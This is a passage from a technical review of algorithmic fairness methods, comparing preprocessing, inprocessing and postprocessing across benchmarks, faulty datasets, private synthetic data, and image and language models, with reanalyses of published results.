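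*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulated a population in which 20% of people belong to the smaller group, 20% of each group is qualified, and the two groups' true positive rates are 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of measuring that gap to within one percentage point, a researcher would need at least 96,000 labeled cases, including only 3,840 qualified members of the smaller group. The paper's test sets had 10,054 people for Adult, 2,056 for COMPAS and 334 for German credit. With samples of 50 to 200 people, the measured gap often had the wrong sign.

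A larger test set does not reduce the variation caused by randomness in training. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the seed. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.7 percentage points. That is 2.7 times the width of the usual 95% interval, which reflects only the choice of test recordings. When they almost quadrupled the size of another test set, the interval became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

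Retraining can also change the verdicts of a fairness audit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that retraining a neural network with a new seed changed 6 of 60 verdicts. Four were about whether a gap was statistically significant, and two were about whether the groups were close enough to count as equivalent.

### One setting for every method

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*, presented at ICLR in 2024) to remove inconsistencies between studies. They found that published accuracies on Adult differed by up to 0.17 from paper to paper, partly because researchers prepared and split the data differently. Their benchmark uses the same data preparation, network design and training schedule for every method on a given tabular dataset. It covers 14 datasets, including images, and seven inprocessing methods, three of which are versions of one fairness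 penalty. For each method, they varied the seed and how strongly it enforced fairness, but kept the other training settings fixed. The study took 45,079 training runs.

Each unconstrained model was first trained ten times, with a different data split and random seed each time. The table gives averages and standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | People | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
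|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, gender | 1,000 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 29.0 ± 6.7 |
| Adult, gender | 45,222 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| Census income, race | 195,665 | 82.4 ± 0.1 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |

The gap varied roughly six to nine times as much as accuracy in every row. On German credit, the gap is only slightly larger than its standard deviation, and Han and colleagues advise against using that dataset to test fairness.

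The method with the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness was a penalty called HSIC, short for Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion. It measures how strongly the model's scores depend on group membership by comparing pairs of people. With two groups, it is proportional to:

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Two people are similar here if their scores are close. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. If the groups' scores differ, people resemble members of their own group more than members of the other, and the penalty rises. HSIC can also detect when two groups have the same average score but a different spread, which a simpler penalty on the gap in average scores would miss.

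HSIC did particularly well on tabular data and less well on images. Adversarial training was unstable, and raising its fairness strength didn't reliably make the model fairer.

### What changes when every method is tuned

Using the same settings for every method can favor the methods that happen to suit them. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) tested this by rerunning the benchmark's code on seven tables. It ran the same seven methods, each at three fairness strengths, with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture per table. Batch size is the number of examples the network processes before each update, and the learning rate controls how large the update is.

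On Adult, HSIC had the best trade-off in the benchmark's original setting. In other settings, the prejudice remover and a penalty on the acceptance gap did as well or better. With a very large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to train properly. In that setting, adversarial training and LAFTR, which also uses an adversary, scored well on fairness, although neither had stood out in the others.

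HSIC was also not clearly the best method on COMPAS or German credit, which wasn't visible in the benchmark's pooled averages. Ganesh and colleagues link this to batch size. HSIC estimates dependence from the pairs of people in a batch, and the benchmark used batches of 32 (496 pairs) for these two small datasets and 1,024 (more than 500,000 pairs) for Adult.

LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but was competitive on COMPAS. The benchmark paper attributes this to COMPAS having the fewest input columns. That explanation is doubtful, because the paper's description of the datasets lists 405 columns for COMPAS after preparation and only 58 for German credit.

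When they compared each method's Pareto frontier across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit. They conclude that most methods can perform comparably once tuned, so developers might choose between them on other grounds, such as running time.

That conclusion is probably right for the large tables but weaker for the small ones. The frontiers combine runs that differ only in their seed, so each frontier keeps the luckiest results. On a dataset as noisy as German credit, seven methods of unequal quality could easily look alike. A developer who can train only once may also care more about how a method performs with ordinary settings than about its best result.

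The study covered only inprocessing, so it can't show whether tuning would change the ranking of the three stages. It does suggest that a comparison using one inprocessing method at one setting is a poor test of inprocessing as a whole.

### Do the gaps disappear when variance is reduced?

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues questioned whether common datasets contain much unfairness to correct. They studied how much results depend on which records a model is trained on. For each of ten data splits, they drew 101 random resamples of the training data and trained a model on each. The datasets included COMPAS, Adult, German credit, census tasks and up to 576,978 mortgage applications.

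Among 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, one had an error rate 9 percentage points higher for non-white defendants than for white ones, while another had an error rate 7 points higher for white defendants, so a study that trained only one forest could have reported a disparity in either direction.

To reduce the variance, Cooper and colleagues combined the 101 models by vote. The combined model made a decision only if at least 87 of the 101 votes matched, the number needed for two randomly chosen models to agree at least 75% of the time. Otherwise it abstained and left the case to some other process. In a second version, each voter was a group of 51 models, which made the votes more consistent and abstentions rarer.

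They concluded that error rates were close to equal across groups in almost every task once they accounted for variance, even without a fairness method. Adult was one of two exceptions. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they reported gaps of only 2 to 4 percentage points in false positive and false negative rates.

However, equalized odds compares the false positive rate among people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate among those who did. The reported rates must instead be shares of the whole group, because for non-white defendants the false positive rate of 14.7% and the false negative rate of 18.3% add up to exactly the total error rate of 33.0%. Recalculating the rates from the published figures gives much larger gaps, shown here in percentage points.

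| COMPAS, logistic regression | Average single model | Vote of 101 models | Vote of 101 ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases left undecided | 0% | 22–23% | 4% |
| Gap in predictions of reoffending | 14.5 | 18.7 | 15.6 |
| False positive gap, as reported | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| False positive gap, recalculated | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| True positive gap, recalculated | 16 | 21 | 18 |

Reducing the variance made the models more accurate but left the gaps about as large or made them larger. On Adult, which group does worse depends on whether the missed high earners are divided by everyone in the group or only by its high earners. High earners whom the random forest missed made up 11.6% of all men and 5.3% of all women, but among high earners alone, it missed about 37% of the men and 46% of the women.

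The claim that fairness methods are often unnecessary on these datasets therefore doesn't hold for equalized odds or demographic parity on COMPAS. The evidence that single models are unreliable is still valid, because it includes differences in total error rates, which the choice of denominator doesn't affect.

### Choosing a flattering result

A developer could exploit this variation by training a thousand models and publishing only the fairest. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) showed in *One Model Many Scores* that someone could get a similar effect with a single model by changing how they evaluate it. They call this fairness hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant.

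One study used the census task on public health insurance and measured equalized odds by race. It varied nine choices in building a model, such as whether to group ages into bands, which algorithm to use and where to set the threshold. The combinations gave 61,440 versions, whose equalized-odds gaps ranged from 0 to 1. The method of splitting the data explained 38% of the variation in the gap, and its interaction with the threshold explained another 31%. Five repetitions with different seeds gave very similar results.

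They then evaluated each model in 28 ways. Some evaluations compared white people with everyone else, while others compared every racial group separately. Some left out small groups, and some used only people from Los Angeles or only US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the gap varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model had the worst possible gap of 1 under the main evaluation and a gap of 0 under another.

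These extremes are largely due to tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups, so a handful of people can raise it to 1. A comparison of two large groups would be much harder to manipulate. Still, a single fairness figure means little unless the reader knows who was counted.

Simson and colleagues propose multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology, as a remedy. The researcher lists the decisions in a study, runs every reasonable combination and reports the full range of results instead of one. This can take a lot of computation, but a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important decisions almost as well as the full set. For fairness methods, a researcher could report how often each one ranks first across all the reasonable combinations.

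Someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable, because a long list of dubious options can make a solid finding look fragile and a short list can hide a real problem. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out small groups, but they include that option to show its effects.

### What a comparison of the stages needs

A researcher comparing preprocessing, inprocessing and postprocessing should repeat the whole experiment with new splits and seeds, and compare methods within each split. If a test set contains unusually difficult cases from one group, those cases affect every method's score, so the difference between two methods' scores varies less from split to split than either score does.

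The results also need intervals that reflect variation from both the test sample and retraining. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data and measures the gap each time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable for extremely small groups. For example, if a group has five qualified people and the model accepts all five, every resample gives a true positive rate of 100%. The interval for that group's rate then has zero width, even though five people are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

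Tuning budgets should be equal because a method with more attempts is more likely to get a lucky result. Suppose chance moves a method's measured fairness gap by a standard deviation of 0.03, and the errors are normally distributed. The best of 5 equally good runs will look about 0.035 fairer than average, and the best of 50 about 0.067 fairer. Two identical methods could therefore appear to differ by three percentage points just because one had ten times as many attempts.

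Equal budgets can mean equal numbers of attempts or equal computing time. The two differ greatly for exponentiated gradient, which retrains its base model many times in each attempt. Giving every method 50 attempts favors it over a method that trains once per attempt, while giving every method the same number of hours lets it try far fewer settings. Thorough tuning also takes a lot of computing time. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which searched for the best settings separately for each method and dataset, used more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

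Researchers should choose settings on validation data, so that a model selected partly by luck doesn't get an inflated test score.

By these standards, Cruz and Hardt's study is stronger than most, because it used equal tuning budgets and separate validation data. Luck in model selection also worked against postprocessing. They chose the model for postprocessing before using the test data, but the rival models it had to match could be the ones that happened to score best on that data.

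## Do the results hold on other tables and on faulty or synthetic data?

Much of the research on fairness methods relies on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German credit in 35, while more than 100 datasets appeared only once. Researchers still use these three datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS, and *FairRF* (2026) tests a new method on all three plus the Bank data.

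Fabris and colleagues think the three became standard because influential early papers used them, which gave later researchers a reason to use them too. All three have faults that can affect a comparison of methods.

### What is wrong with the standard datasets

Adult comes from a US census survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. No lender or employer makes that decision, and the cut-off is unusually high. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that the median income at the time was $26,000. The cut-off was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting that none of them earned more than $50,000. Logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, even though models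 often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

The COMPAS labels have a different problem, because they record whether police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, note that arrests depend on where and how police patrol, so the error is likely to differ by race. Criminal history, one of the main features, has the same weakness. Race, the sensitive attribute, may also be unreliable. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice records in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had designated as Black.

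The most widely used COMPAS file also contains a mistake. ProPublica journalists compiled it for a 2016 investigation, and it should include only defendants screened by April 1, 2014, whom they could follow for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had applied this cut-off only to people with no new arrest. The file therefore includes 998 people screened later, all of whom had a new arrest. Including them raises the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also lets any model given the screening date infer the label of everyone screened after the cut-off, because they all have the same one.

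This mistake affects some measures much more than others. The false positive rate for the COMPAS tool is unchanged because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and Barenstein found little change in accuracy or the false negative rate. But a model trained on the file learns inflated probabilities. If the 998 extra people resemble the others who were rearrested, a defendant with a true 41% chance of rearrest gets a score of about 0.5, so a study that uses a threshold of 0.5 applies a stricter rule than it appears to.

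German credit has only 1,000 rows, from loans that a regional bank made between 1973 and 1975. It leaves out everyone the bank refused, and bad loans were deliberately oversampled. Its most damaging fault is the way it combines sex and marital status in one column. Fabris and colleagues explain that one code in this column covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, although the original documentation described it as women only. Nobody can recover the sex of these borrowers from the data, even with the corrected release from 2019.

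Comparisons by sex on German credit, including those by Biswas and Rajan and by Chen and colleagues, therefore compare two mixed groups. The methods still had a gap between the groups to reduce, so the results are a weak test of the algorithms, but they are not evidence about women and men.

Results also vary with how researchers prepare the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reports that researchers often leave out minority groups and fail to document choices that affect measured fairness. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson and Fabris, 2025) provides 44 tabular datasets with shared code, so that studies can use a wider range of data and prepare it consistently.

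### Moving Adult's income cut-off

Ding and colleagues tested how much Adult's $50,000 income cut-off matters. They traced the dataset to its original census files and rebuilt it as 49,531 records with exact incomes. They then varied the cut-off from about $6,000 to $70,000 and, at each value, compared learned fair representations (preprocessing), exponentiated gradient (inprocessing) and a postprocessing method, all with gradient boosting as the base model.

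Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000, probably because more people fall on the favorable side of a lower cut-off, which leaves room for a larger gap in acceptance rates. When exponentiated gradient enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had the favorable label that it was hard to compare the methods' gaps in true positive rates.

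Studies that use the original Adult data may therefore understate how much fairness interventions reduce accuracy. Ding and colleagues' experiment is less useful for ranking the methods, because they tuned learned fair representations only at the $50,000 cut-off and ran exponentiated gradient with its default settings.

### Five census tasks as replacements

Ding and colleagues also drew on the American Community Survey to build five new tasks, which Cruz and Hardt later used. The table shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, of logistic regression and of gradient boosting, all on 2018 data for the whole country.

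| Task | People included | Prediction | Common outcome | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Workers over 16 | Earns over $50,000 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Public coverage | Under 65, income below $30,000 | Has public health insurance | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| Mobility | Aged 18 to 35 | Has the same address as a year ago | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Employment | Aged 16 to 90 | Has a job | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
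| Travel time | Workers over 16 | Commutes for over 20 minutes | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

On mobility and travel time, logistic regression is barely more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction. Researchers who applied fairness methods to it would have almost no accuracy to lose, and could wrongly conclude that improving fairness does not reduce accuracy.

Each task is available for 50 states and Puerto Rico over five years, so researchers can test the same method on different populations. On the income task, enforcing demographic parity by postprocessing reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Learned fair representations narrowed the gap in acceptance rates by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Models that met demographic parity in the state where Ding and colleagues trained them often failed to meet it in other states. Results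 varied less over time than between states. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their gaps in acceptance rates stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method.

Ding and colleagues also compared a single model fitted to the whole country with separate models for each state. The gap here is the acceptance rate for white people minus the rate for Black people, in percentage points.

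| Method | Accuracy, one national model | Gap | Accuracy, state models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient boosting) | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Group thresholds were more accurate than learned fair representations and far closer to parity. This extends Cruz and Hardt's result to demographic parity, but the comparison covers only one preprocessing method.

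The new tasks leave several problems unsolved. They cover only the United States, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and the standard income task keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that it can replace Adult directly. The tasks are still predictions that no institution uses to make decisions. Fabris and colleagues also note that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. If some groups do so more than others, the income task has label bias.

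The census tasks may also suit postprocessing unusually well. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat group thresholds on them, because gradient boosting probably predicts these outcomes about as well as any model could. Cruz and Hardt's experiments are consistent with that conjecture. But if it is right, results on these tasks cannot show which stage works best when good scores are unavailable.

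### Training on private synthetic records

Angelozzi and Arcolezi gave all three stages worse training data. A hospital or bank that cannot share real records may release synthetic ones, which describe artificial people but keep the overall patterns. To limit what these reveal about any real person, it can generate them with differential privacy. A randomized procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs O:

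P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O)

A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.05, changing one person's record can make any output at most 1.05 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 20 it is about 485 million, which guarantees almost no protection.

Their main generator, the Adaptive Iterative Mechanism (AIM), counts how often values occur together in small sets of columns, such as income and education. It adds random noise to the counts, estimates a full distribution that fits them and draws artificial people from it. The noise can distort the data more for small groups, because an error of 10 people changes a count of 5,000 by only 0.2% but can double a count of 10.

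Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared four pipelines, all tested on real people whose records the generator had not seen:

1. Real training data and no fairness method.
2. Synthetic training data and no fairness method.
3. Real training data and a fairness method.
4. Synthetic training data and a fairness method.

They used Adult (47,621 people), COMPAS (5,050), the census income task for Utah (16,337) and a simulated dataset with built-in bias (30,000). For Utah, they set the income cut-off at the local median of about $38,000, which is less extreme than Adult's. The base models were logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They tried 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20 and repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

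The eight fairness methods came from AIF360. Three were preprocessing methods (reweighing, the disparate impact remover and learned fair representations), two were inprocessing (exponentiated gradient and grid search) and three were postprocessing (the reject option, equalized-odds flipping and calibrated equalized odds).

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined performance and fairness into one score:

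√(0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × g²)

U is accuracy or the F1 score, and g is the gap in acceptance rates or true positive rates. A perfect model scores zero. In each case, a stage's result comes from its best-scoring method, excluding calibrated equalized odds. In the table, negative changes are improvements.

| Comparison on synthetic data | Outcome | Average change | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|
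| Any fairness method against none | True positive gap | −0.119 | 72.6% |
| Any fairness method against none | Acceptance gap | −0.088 | 74.4% |
| Any fairness method against none | Gap in accuracy between groups | +0.020 | 40.0% |
| Postprocessing against preprocessing | Combined score | −0.020 | 72.8% |
| Postprocessing against inprocessing | Combined score | −0.029 | 79.2% |

For two models with no gap left, a score difference of 0.020 corresponds to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, and 0.029 corresponds to 4.2. Postprocessing therefore leads by enough to matter, although it lost in about a quarter of cases. The p-values were extremely small, but they exaggerate the certainty because many of the roughly 11,000 comparisons reuse the same trained models.

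Postprocessing stayed stable across privacy budgets mainly because of the reject option and flipping. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of an unconstrained model on the same synthetic data, but reduced the gap less. Grid search made little difference. Reweighing reduced acceptance gaps steadily with a moderate loss of accuracy. Learned fair representations nearly eliminated the gaps but lost the most accuracy, and on COMPAS they sometimes removed one of the two outcomes entirely, so no model could be trained.

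Angelozzi and Arcolezi's explanation is that postprocessing needs only predictions that still separate likely positives from likely negatives, whereas methods at the earlier stages have to learn a correction from distorted records. With a second generator, the trade-offs followed the same pattern, but accuracy stayed well below accuracy with real data, even with a large privacy budget. The journal has marked their code and data as reproduced.

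### Did postprocessing have an unfair advantage?

In the main experiment, the postprocessing methods used 20% of the real records to decide which predictions to change, while the preprocessing and inprocessing methods used only synthetic records. Using real records weakened the privacy protection, because the privacy guarantee did not cover them.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore repeated the experiment with synthetic records for this step too. The change mattered more at budgets below 1, where the noise is greatest, but the reject option and flipping still had the best overall trade-offs. They plot these results but do not recalculate the win rates, so the size of the remaining lead is unclear.

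A second check tested whether poor tuning had limited inprocessing's performance. It tried 25 combinations of settings for exponentiated gradient and 25 for grid search, varying settings such as the number of training rounds or the range of penalties. The trade-offs changed only slightly. However, the paper plots results from this check only for XGBoost on COMPAS, and each method's tolerance was kept fixed.

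The fixed tolerance matters because the combined score tends to favor closing the gap completely. The bank's three models from the earlier example have accuracies of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78 and true positive gaps of 0.20, 0.10 and zero. All three are on the same Pareto frontier, but they score 0.190, 0.158 and 0.156, so the model with no gap gets the best score. A method set to leave some of the gap open can get a worse score without being a worse method. The unequal tolerances that Cruz and Hardt criticized in earlier comparisons may therefore have favored postprocessing here.

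The scoring may also help explain why flipping did so well here but poorly in earlier studies. The experiment is good evidence that postprocessing still works when the training data are noisy, but weaker evidence that postprocessing would outperform inprocessing if both had to leave the same gap.

### Searching for datasets where a method fails

Islam and colleagues found that postprocessing still worked well with errors in the features, but not with errors in the recorded group and label. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied a harsher test in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, asking whether common advice about fairness still holds on "neighbor" datasets, which resemble the original but come from a slightly different causal process.

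On Adult, for example, an algorithm that looks for causes could not tell whether sex influences occupation or the reverse. Monjezi and colleagues treated each answer as a separate model of how the data arose. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Infer a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and list the versions that fit the data equally well.
2. Estimate the strength of each link, producing 1,000 variants of each version.
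3. Generate artificial people from these variants and discard any who are too unlike the real ones.
4. Search for two datasets on which the same advice leads to opposite results.

They applied this to six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and a heart disease dataset of only 297 people. Faulty labels and missing data partly motivated the work, but the method models these problems as changes to the causal process and does not corrupt individual records. To simulate distribution shift, they changed how common the favorable label was. Such shifts happen in practice. In one pair of census samples they cite, 30% of people earned over $50,000 in 2015 and 39% did in 2016.

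The results could reverse between versions of the same dataset. Removing sex from the features narrowed the true positive gap by 0.13 on one version of Adult and widened it by 0.09 on another, while the F1 scores differed by no more than 0.01. Monjezi and colleagues also tested two postprocessing methods, group thresholds and calibrated equalized odds, and found that neither was robust in most cases. Some choices, such as the settings of logistic regression, were more robust.

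Postprocessing did poorly in a search designed to find failures. A method counts as not robust if it fails on one neighbor dataset, even if it works on nearly all the others. Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured average performance, so both findings can be true. The search also doesn't establish how the stages rank, because for the earlier stages it tested feature selection and model settings rather than methods such as reweighing or exponentiated gradient. Those methods might have failed just as often.

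### Healthcare data

In their FAIR-CARE study, Criscuolo and colleagues replaced the standard datasets with seven healthcare datasets, which they chose partly because earlier fairness evaluations had not used them. They paired these with sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age to make 11 tasks, and tested 12 fairness methods with six base models, from logistic regression to boosted trees. They also grouped the datasets by whether the outcome, the sensitive attribute and their combination were balanced or skewed.

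Criscuolo and colleagues report 69,696 configurations, far more than earlier comparisons, but most of that number comes from evaluating each combination in many ways. Six base models, 12 methods and 11 tasks make 792 combinations. They evaluated each one in 88 ways, using four performance measures, 11 fairness measures and two ways of comparing fairness before and after the intervention.

They found that fairness methods often but not always reduced performance, and some improved fairness with very little loss. Their main rankings show the best method within each stage for a given kind of dataset, fairness measure or base model. A hospital that has already decided on postprocessing could use these rankings to choose a method, but they do not establish whether the stages rank differently on medical data.

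## Do the results carry over to images and language models?

Cruz and Hardt found that group thresholds matched or beat every other method, but they tested only tabular data. Images and text usually require large neural networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. Satisfying a fairness constraint on those data may then be little evidence that the model will satisfy it on new cases. An image also has no column for sex or race, so the developer may not know which group's threshold to apply.

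There is little evidence on how preprocessing, inprocessing and postprocessing compare on images and language models. Only three of the studies below include all three stages: a 2026 image benchmark, the text experiments in *OxonFair*, and a 2026 comparison of language models with conventional methods on tables. None of them was designed to rank the stages.

### Gaps that vanish in training

Suppose the bank's model memorized all 200 applicants in its records. It would accept every qualified applicant and refuse everyone else, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly on those records, however badly it treated new applicants. A penalty for violating either criterion would be zero, but a penalty for violating demographic parity would still have an effect, because the memorized labels give the two groups acceptance rates of 50% and 20%.

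Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, made this argument general by dividing the gap between two groups' error rates on new data into parts:

gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

N is error from inconsistent labels, B is error from patterns the model cannot represent, and V is the extra error from learning from one limited sample. In a simple model, N and B dominate, and both are visible in the training data. In an image classifier, both are close to zero, because each image usually has one recorded label and the network can fit them all. The remaining gap between the groups is |V_A − V_B|, which is not visible in the training data. Zietlow and colleagues found that methods that narrowed the gap on new photographs generally did so by lowering accuracy for every group.

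In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested fairness penalties on 223,413 chest X-rays. Their network detected five conditions, and they compared its AUROC for men and women. The table gives the average gap.

| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal average loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
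| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Two of the penalties appear to have made the network much less fair on the test set, but it had only 234 images. On about 45,000 validation images, the gaps were all close to 0.01 or below, which suggests that the penalties had little effect. The penalties also targeted losses, error rates or acceptance rates, so they could have evened those out without narrowing a gap in AUROC. The equal-loss penalty narrowed the test gap between the sexes but widened the gap between age groups.

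Models for tables can overfit in the same way. *OxonFair* applied the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues to a decision tree with default settings on Adult. On the training data, the tree was 100% accurate and had no gap in true positive rates. On new people, it was 81% accurate with a gap of 8.8 percentage points. Careful tuning can usually prevent this on tables, but it is much harder to avoid with images. Overfitting therefore seriously limits inprocessing methods that equalize error rates on the training data.

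### Setting thresholds on fresh data

*OxonFair* avoids the problem by choosing group thresholds on validation data. For images and text, where the group may be unknown, it works in three steps:

1. Train a network with two outputs: f(x), the score for the task, and g(x), an estimate of the person's group.
2. On validation data with known groups, search for the thresholds t that give the best performance within the fairness limit.
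3. Give the favourable decision if f(x) − t · g(x) ≥ 0.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the network's group estimate for a photograph is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The threshold for that photograph is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same internal features, so the developer can merge them into a single output with weights w_f − t · w_g. The merged network looks like an ordinary classifier, but its decisions still depend on each person's apparent group.

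Held-out data alone may not be enough. Cherepanova and colleagues also applied their penalties to held-out X-rays, and the test gaps were still larger than the unconstrained network's. A network with millions of weights can overfit held-out images too, whereas *OxonFair* fits only one threshold per group.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the developers predicted visible attributes and measured the gap in true positive rates between men and women. For attributes strongly related to gender, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 86.7% and a gap of 26.4 points. *OxonFair* reduced the gap to 3.9 points, with an accuracy of 85.8%. Among the rival methods, all inprocessing, adversarial training left a gap of 25.0 points, and separate classifiers for each group, built on one shared network, left a gap of 6.5 points.

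The text experiments use the language model BERT and test interventions at all three stages. The tasks are detecting hate speech on Twitter and detecting toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset. The sensitive attribute is gender in the first task and religion in the second. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Stage | Twitter: F1 | Twitter: gap | Jigsaw: F1 | Jigsaw: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
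| None | – | 40.8 | 21.4 | 42.1 | 7.3 |
| Swapping words such as "he" and "she" | Preprocessing | 43.2 | 16.0 | 40.4 | 9.0 |
| Resampling small groups | Preprocessing | 38.2 | 19.1 | 39.1 | 9.7 |
| Demographic parity penalty | Inprocessing | 37.2 | 17.9 | 44.5 | 3.7 |
| Equal opportunity penalty | Inprocessing | 32.0 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 4.6 |
| *OxonFair*, set to maximize F1 | Postprocessing | 44.6 | 2.1 | 44.4 | 3.8 |

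Postprocessing did much better than the other methods on Twitter, but a training penalty did equally well on Jigsaw. *OxonFair* also had an advantage on F1, because it tuned its thresholds to maximize that score. A stricter comparison would have tuned every method's threshold for F1.

### Benchmarks on medical images

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), the first large benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, tested no postprocessing methods. It compared an unconstrained network with one preprocessing method, which resampled small groups, and nine methods that changed training. The researchers trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, including X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs.

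No method beat the unconstrained network by a statistically significant margin on overall AUROC, AUROC for the worst-served group or the gap between groups. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and uses no group information, ranked best on the first two measures. But half the datasets had 550 images or fewer and counted as much in the rankings as the X-ray collections with hundreds of thousands, so the benchmark could have missed modest improvements.

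The rule for choosing among trained models did make a difference. Zong and colleagues compared the usual rule, which picks the model with the best overall performance, with one that picks the model on the Pareto frontier that does best for its worst-served group. The second rule significantly improved results for that group without a significant loss overall. If a study uses different selection rules for different methods, this effect could look like an advantage of one method.

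They also tested models on images from a different hospital or type of scanner. Some methods that ranked above the unconstrained network on familiar images fell below it on the new ones. *FairMedFM* (2024) later extended this kind of benchmark to 20 foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for many uses.

### From photographs to vision-language models

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* covers seven image datasets: four of people, two of skin conditions and one of birds on misleading backgrounds. It tests five methods that change the data, six that change training and two that it classes as postprocessing. One of these two, deep feature reweighting, changes the model by retraining the network's last layer. The other, *OxonFair*, is left out of the overall rankings because it cannot handle a task with seven possible answers. So the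 rankings include no method that leaves the trained model unchanged.

The researchers ran 100 to 200 searches for good settings for each method on each dataset, and averaged the results over five runs. They also tuned the unconstrained network and selected the version that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. This makes it a stronger baseline than a network chosen for overall accuracy.

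Most fairness methods did not reliably beat that baseline. The main exception was RandAugment, which makes random changes to training images, such as rotating or shifting them, and uses no group data. It raised accuracy on all seven datasets, but the accuracy gap between groups also grew on five of them, usually by less than one percentage point. It improved equalized odds on four datasets and worsened it on two. The benchmark recommends RandAugment for improving both accuracy and fairness, but the evidence is much stronger for accuracy than for fairness.

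How well the other methods do depends on the fairness measure. These are selected results for recognizing wavy hair in CelebA, with gaps measured between men and women.

| Method | Stage | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized-odds gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, well tuned | – | 86.6% | 6.8 | 18.1 |
| RandAugment | Preprocessing | 86.7% | 6.8 | 18.3 |
| Fairness penalty (GapReg) | Inprocessing | 85.6% | 5.9 | 6.1 |
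| *OxonFair* | Postprocessing | 86.5% | 6.9 | 21.9 |

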